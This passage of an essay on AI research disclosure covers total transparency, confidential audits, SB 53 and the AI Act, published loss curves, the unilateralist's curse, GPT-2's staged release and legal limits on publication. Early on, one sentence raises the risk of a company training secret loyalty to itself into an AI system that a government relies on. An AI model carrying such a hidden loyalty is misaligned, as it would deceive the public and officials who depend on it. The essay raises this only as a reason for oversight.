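| Remedy | What outsiders learn | Who learns it | What competitors gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Architectures, training code and experiments, but not weights or customer data | Everyone | Nearly all of a company's methods |
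| Confidential access | Whatever a company provides or the law obliges it to hand over | Chosen auditors or officials | Nothing, unless somebody leaks it |
| Publishing measurements without methods | How fast models are improving, but not how | Everyone | A view of their rival's position, and a hint about which kinds of training still pay off |

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, proposed total research transparency as part of its Plan A, under which the United States and China would jointly regulate frontier AI. Roughly, everyone could see whatever a company's researchers can see and run any experiment they can run. Nobody, including the researchers, would have direct access to the weights.

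Cotra thinks this would make oversight far simpler. Outsiders would not have to guess in advance which facts matter, and they could discuss the facts with anyone. Rules could be less exact, because researchers at competing companies would notice when a company broke the spirit of one, and they know the most and have the best incentive to object. A company would also find it much harder to train secret loyalty to itself into a system that a government relies on.

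Cotra says the downside is that companies would lose "ludicrously valuable IP" and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. Cotra expects the world to settle for something more limited based on outside audits, which are METR's own line of work.

Total transparency also depends on the rest of Plan A. If governments have agreed on limits to development, a company that learns a better architecture from a rival can't simply use it to race ahead. Without such limits, publication would give every developer with enough compute the leader's methods, and the leader would lose the head start that might have let it pause. Even with an agreement, countries outside it would get the methods. A company that published everything on its own would therefore help its rivals without the limits that are supposed to make publication safe.

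### Confidential access and the law

Giving secrets to a few auditors adds little to the risk of a leak if many employees already know them. In the earlier example, 1,000 employees each have a 99.9% chance of keeping the secret. Adding 20 equally reliable auditors lowers the chance that nobody reveals it from 36.8% to 36.0%. If each auditor has only a 99% chance of keeping it, the overall chance falls to about 30%. Choosing auditors carefully therefore matters, but the added risk is a weak reason to exclude them all.

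Anthropic's stated reason for its redactions also applies much less to private disclosure. It declined to give the unredacted METR report to a committee of the British House of Commons, saying that publication could help other developers. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied on 4 December that this did not rule out sharing the report in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. The committee's members or staff could leak the report, as politicians sometimes do, but the committee does not train AI models itself. In the United States, the journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, an idea Mowshowitz supports.

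Some laws already require AI companies to disclose information, but only the European Union's AI Act requires them to disclose much about architecture. The Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026.

| Legal duty | Who gets the information | What it has to include about architecture |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: report on each new frontier model | The public | Nothing |
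| SB 53: summary of catastrophic risks from models used inside the company | California's Office of Emergency Services | Nothing specific |
| AI Act: technical documentation | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | The architecture, number of weights, main design choices and training methods |
| AI Act: information for firms that build on the model | Those firms | The architecture and number of weights, with protection for trade secrets |

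SB 53 mainly covers safety policies, risk assessments and serious incidents. Large developers must publish a safety framework. They can redact it to protect trade secrets if they describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives companies a reason to answer questions like METR's honestly. But the law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and according to a post by McCandlish that 机器之心 reported, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less. A powerful model with a more efficient architecture can therefore fall outside the law.

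The AI Act gives officials more information, though a company can meet its basic documentation duty with very little detail. The EU's voluntary code of practice includes a documentation form that recommends about 20 words on the architecture and gives a transformer as an example. OpenAI's description of GPT-4 as "Transformer-style" would nearly be enough. Such an answer might not reveal whether a model reasons in vectors. However, the European Commission can ask for more, and it can request access to the source code when it evaluates a model. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential.

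The larger gap is that the Act's duties mostly apply to models that companies put on the European market. A company that uses a model only for its own research may not have to document it for the AI Office. Such models supplied some of the most important evidence in METR's assessment.

### Publishing measurements without methods

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. This is the average error in predicting the next token, before reinforcement learning. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token in a text the model has not seen, take the probability p that it gave to the correct token, then average the negative logarithms:

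loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

If a model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) / 3 ≈ 0.77. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. This means the typical probability the models gave the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

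Pachocki acknowledged that the figures show competitors where OpenAI stands, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Competitors may learn more from how the loss changed over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improved quickly. A rival that had given up on better pretraining now knows that OpenAI found a way to improve it, though not how. OpenAI also left out how much compute each model used, so neither rivals nor regulators can tell whether the gains came from better methods or more compute.

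Kaplan responded on 4 December with Anthropic's own curve, which included three unreleased models from August, September and November. According to 机器之心, the November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and was clearly more capable than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Outsiders could now see that an unreleased model was ahead of the public ones, which they could not have learned from product launches. The policy lawyer Nathan Calvin had suspected that the unredacted METR report contained Anthropic's loss figures. If so, Anthropic considered the figures too sensitive to publish in November but published them in December, after a competitor had published its own.

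Loss is a poor basis for regulation on its own because it doesn't measure what a model gains from later training, which accounts for most of the improvement from GPT-4o to o3. Pachocki proposed that laboratories stop at agreed levels of loss until they can monitor their models well enough. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Anthropic objected that such a limit would encourage laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and that laboratories could use the wait to find better ways to train.

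Outsiders also cannot compare the two companies directly. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each used its own text and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. OpenAI took its test text from its own private code, so nobody else can repeat the measurement. An auditor could solve both problems by testing every company's models on the same hidden text and dividing the total error by the number of characters instead of tokens. Suppose one model splits a text of 1,000 characters into 250 tokens with an average loss of 1.0, and another splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.2. The second has a higher loss per token, but its total error is 240, compared with 250 for the first, so it predicts the text better. Companies would not have to reveal anything about their architectures, but the auditor would have to keep the text secret so that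 they could not train on it.

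## Who should decide whether an advance is published?

The people who make an AI discovery, or their employer, usually decide whether to publish it. If several groups make the same discovery, the group least worried about it decides for all of them. Conferences, companies and non-profits have tried to involve more people in the decision, but their procedures often come too late or depend on the laboratory's goodwill. Governments can punish the theft of a secret, but the US government has little power to stop a private laboratory from publishing its own unclassified research.

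### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose that five groups each discover a training method that would do more harm than good if published. Each considers the matter honestly and has a 20% chance of wrongly judging publication safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this problem the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. The problem arises because the group with the most optimistic estimate decides the outcome. Nobody in the example is selfish, and the groups' estimates need not be biased on average.

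In their model, publishing has a true value V, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Each of N groups estimates V with a random error, and F(x) is the chance that an error is below x. A harmful result then comes out with probability

P = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ

If V is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a single group publishes 16% of the time. The chance that at least one group publishes is about 50% with four groups and 82% with ten.

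The problem reverses when any one party can block a release, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can block a resolution. DeepMind's reported vetting may work this way if each colleague a researcher has to persuade can block publication. The table compares four rules for five groups that each have a 20% chance of misjudging a result in either direction.

| Who has to favour publication | Chance that a harmful result comes out | Chance that a beneficial result stays hidden |
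|---|---|---|
| Any one group | 67% | 0.03% |
| One group chosen in advance | 20% | 20% |
| A majority | 6% | 6% |
| All five groups | 0.03% | 67% |

Majority voting looks very good in this example because the mistakes are independent. Researchers at leading laboratories read the same papers and often change employers, so they probably make some of the same mistakes. If all five groups always made the same mistake, every figure in the table would be 20%.

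Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which says that people acting for the common good should become less willing to act alone, by enough to offset the unilateralist's curse. Groups that could each publish an advance could start by sharing their evidence and reasoning. If that is impossible, each could ask what it would believe if it knew that it was the most optimistic. In one version of the model, a group that is the only one able to publish should do so whenever it estimates the value of publication to be above zero. If four groups are able to publish, each should do so only if its estimate is above 1.

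A group can also defer to the others without changing its mind. It could obey existing laws and customs, or the groups could hold a vote. If they can't communicate, each could publish only if it thinks most of them would favor publishing. This rule may suit AI laboratories best, because they often don't know who else has a method and can't discuss it in detail without revealing it.

It is also unclear who should vote. If only those able to publish have a say, the vote leaves out people who never developed the method because they thought it too dangerous, as well as nearly everyone the result would affect.

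One objection is that people who defied their peers have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access presumably would not have. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember such mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that a wider electorate might have supported Ellsberg. They concede that conformity would make matters worse in a group whose members are already too reluctant to act alone.

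That concession matters for AI because the leading US laboratories already have commercial reasons to keep their methods secret. The curse is a greater concern with groups that gain from publishing, such as universities and companies trying to catch up.

### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI tried to set an example of caution with GPT-2. *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019) announced the model alongside a paper and a much smaller version that anyone could download. OpenAI withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset because it feared people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. It then released larger versions in stages.

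| Month in 2019 | Largest version released | What else OpenAI released or shared |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million weights | The paper |
| May | 355 million | Samples of the models' output; larger versions for selected partners |
| August | 774 million | A model legal agreement for sharing models between organisations |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI admitted it was not sure the decision was right. Jack Clark, its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would one day need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, so OpenAI was creating one.

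Many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI was seeking publicity and making its work harder to check, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. AI policy specialists were mostly pleased. Whittlestone and Ovadya report that Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, suggested withholding the model was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that AI research can't progress sustainably unless researchers consider how people might misuse their models.

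The delay gave researchers time to run tests. In a Cornell survey, readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version, and this small difference made OpenAI more willing to release it. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That could mean the caution was unnecessary or that it had worked, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

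The episode also tested whether groups could restrain one another. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. One independent researcher, Connor Leahy, had announced that he would publish his version in defiance of OpenAI, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. OpenAI concluded on 20 August that coordination was "difficult, but possible", since nobody had yet released a full-size model, but two students from Brown University released one two days later.

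A staged release can also fail because of a leak. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

The staged release applied to GPT-2's weights, because the paper had already described the architecture, which was largely a scaled-up GPT-1. OpenAI wrote that the underlying innovations were so central to the field that nobody could control such research "without slowing down the progress of AI as a whole". A laboratory can publish a small model before a large one, but it probably could not stage the release of an architecture in the same way, because a design that lets readers build a small model usually lets them build a large one too, if they can pay for the training.

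OpenAI consulted its partners, but they could not overrule it. It made every decision itself, including whether their findings were a reason to stop.

### Conferences

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring authors to discuss the good and bad effects their work might have on society. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organisers sent 13 papers to ethics advisers after reviewers had praised the technical work but raised ethical concerns. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise their impact statements or remove problematic data. NeurIPS then replaced the separate statement with a checklist, partly because authors wanted more guidance, according to *AI Ethics Statements* (2021).

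Prunkl and colleagues compare this with the institutional review boards that approve experiments on people. Those boards review a project before it starts and consider mainly the direct effects on its participants. NeurIPS asked about all later effects of research that was already finished, which is much harder to answer. When a British funding agency asked nanoscientists to list the risks of their proposed projects, none discussed future effects on society, and some later said they had felt "out of their depth".

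Authors seldom change their research because of an ethical objection. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, studied papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), where reviewers can flag a paper for ethics review. Flagged papers rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Nishi and colleagues found later public versions of 446 flagged papers that the conference had rejected or the authors had withdrawn.

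| What the authors changed in response to the concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing observable | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| The methods, the procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

They also found, in 25 complete review histories, that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after a rejection. But the count leaves out projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. Some flags may also have been mistaken, in which case the authors were right to change nothing.

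Nishi and colleagues want conferences to make authors who resubmit a paper disclose any earlier flags in confidence. Authors may resist this. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), a survey mainly of ICLR 2025 participants, found concern that a paper's earlier rejection would bias new reviewers against it. Under the proposal, only an independent ethics reviewer would assess the earlier flag, and the paper's new reviewers would not see the previous review or scores.

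Conference organisers are accountable for the papers they accept, but their review comes too late to keep a new architecture private, because authors decide what to post online. Google put the transformer paper online six months before presenting it at a conference. After its decisions, ICLR makes every submission public, including the ones it rejected. If it rejected a paper as dangerous, anyone could still read the paper and the reviewers' explanation of the danger.

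### Review inside companies

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, published *Managing the Risks of AI Research* in 2021. The paper advises research leaders to review possible harms well before publication and to commend researchers who identify them. It asks authors to report how large a contribution they claim, what might follow from it and how much compute they used. It suggests that conferences review risky papers through a separate process. It also holds that researchers who make larger contributions have a greater responsibility to consider the effects, which would apply strongly to an architecture like the transformer. All six of the paper's recommendations are voluntary.

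A company can review a discovery before anyone outside knows about it, so its review is the only one of these procedures that could reliably keep an architecture private. Google said in 2019 that it reviewed research for potential abuse before sharing it. According to Whittlestone and Ovadya, Google weighed the possible benefits and harms, how unusual the work was and whether anything could reduce the risk. They warn that without an established and legitimate process, laboratories could use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves.

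Companies can also use internal review to suppress criticism. In late 2020 Google told Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. Google said the paper ignored relevant research. Gebru objected and lost her job. She said Google had fired her, while Google said she had resigned. The paper came out in March 2021. Managers who make such decisions answer to their company's executives and shareholders, and outsiders usually hear of a refusal only if an employee speaks up.

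### Degrees of disclosure

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) proposes a code of conduct that would make such decisions easier to challenge. The code sets out four levels of disclosure for research that makes claims about AI safety, and the last column of the table extends it to architectures.

| Level | What researchers release | What this could mean for a new architecture |
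|---|---|---|
| L0: public | Code, data where legal, evaluation methods and results | The full paper and code |
| L1: public with redactions | The same material without sensitive details, with reasons for the cuts | Test results and safety properties, but not the equations |
| L2: controlled access | Sensitive material, for vetted outsiders only | The full design, for auditors and safety researchers who agree to keep it secret |
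| L3: delayed release | A notice that the work exists and why it is delayed, with the rest to follow | A notice that a new design exists, with a condition for publishing it |

A committee would have to approve each restriction. It would include the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and at least one outside expert, although a company could use its own safety team instead of the expert where the knowledge is proprietary. The members would sign a form that covers five points:

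- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how likely and how serious the harm is
- whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it
- which level of disclosure applies
- when, or under what condition, the committee will reconsider

If any of these is missing, that is a reason to refuse the restriction. A public log would record what kinds of material the researchers withheld and who approved withholding it. Outsiders could appeal to a second committee, and at least half of its members would have to be new.

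This makes particular people accountable, which none of the other procedures does as clearly. The form would be hard to fill in for a general-purpose architecture, though. Nobody in 2017 could have said who would misuse the transformer or how, so the committee would probably have had to let Google publish it. The form covers only misuse, not racing or lost time for safety research. A log entry might also help competitors by showing that a design worth hiding exists. Navaie tested the code's scoring system on eight papers, but the committee procedure is untested.

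### What researchers think

Researchers have supported some review before publication. In autumn 2019, before OpenAI had finished releasing GPT-2, the political scientist Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed people who had published at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. About 17% of those invited, 524 people, took part. In the results, published in 2021, 59% agreed that machine-learning institutions should review their research for potential harms before publishing it. Respondents thought it more important to share a description of the methods and the results than to share the trained model. Many therefore wanted researchers to publish the kind of information that an architecture paper contains.

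People who favour a review do not necessarily want reviewers to have a veto. The survey also predates ChatGPT, and no later one appears to have repeated its questions. University College London surveyed AI researchers in summer 2024, but *Visions, values, voices* (2025) describes that survey as covering their values, their visions for AI and their views on the public's role.

### What governments can forbid

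Trade-secret law helps a company keep a method private but leaves the choice to the company. In the United States, the company can sue an employee who takes the method to a rival, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges, as they did against the former Google engineer Linwei Ding. But a rival may use a method it discovers independently or works out from a product. An employee who believes a secret method breaks the law may disclose it in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report the suspected violation. That protection does not cover telling the public, or reporting a method that is dangerous but legal.

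US export controls generally do not apply to unclassified technology that is freely available to the public, including published research, although some encryption software is an exception. A US laboratory can therefore publish an architecture that Chinese engineers will read, but it might need a licence to send them the same design privately if the design falls into a controlled category. The rules also exempt "fundamental research", but only if the researchers are free to publish it. A company whose managers can block a paper may therefore lose that exemption until the paper is published. In January 2025 the Commerce Department announced controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models, then said in May that it would not enforce them. Those controls did not cover architectures and exempted weights that anyone could download.

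A 1951 law lets the patent office order an applicant to keep an invention secret if a defence agency believes that disclosure would harm national security. The office has to renew the order each year, and the applicant can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation. Outsiders may never learn that the order exists, so they can't hold the officials responsible for it to account. Google applied for a patent on the transformer twenty days before it posted the paper, so officials would have had very little time to see the transformer's importance. A laboratory that never applies for a patent avoids the procedure.

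Outside the patent system, the First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to block a publication in advance (a "prior restraint"). In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers go on printing the Pentagon Papers because the government had not justified stopping them. An architecture paper consists of prose, equations and experimental results, so a court would probably treat it as protected speech. It is less certain that model weights would be protected. The First Amendment restricts only the government, so a company can still forbid its employees to publish.

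The government might also have trouble forcing a company to publish. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled that trade secrets can count as property under the Constitution. If a law required the total research transparency that the AI Futures Project proposed in 2026, the government might therefore have to compensate companies for the trade secrets they lost.

Nuclear weapons are the main exception to the rule against prior restraint. The Atomic Energy Act treats information about their design as secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person has never seen a classified document. No comparable law covers AI architectures. In March 1979 a federal judge used the Act to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. Bostrom and colleagues cite the case as an example of unilateral action. The government dropped the case that September, after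 a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information.
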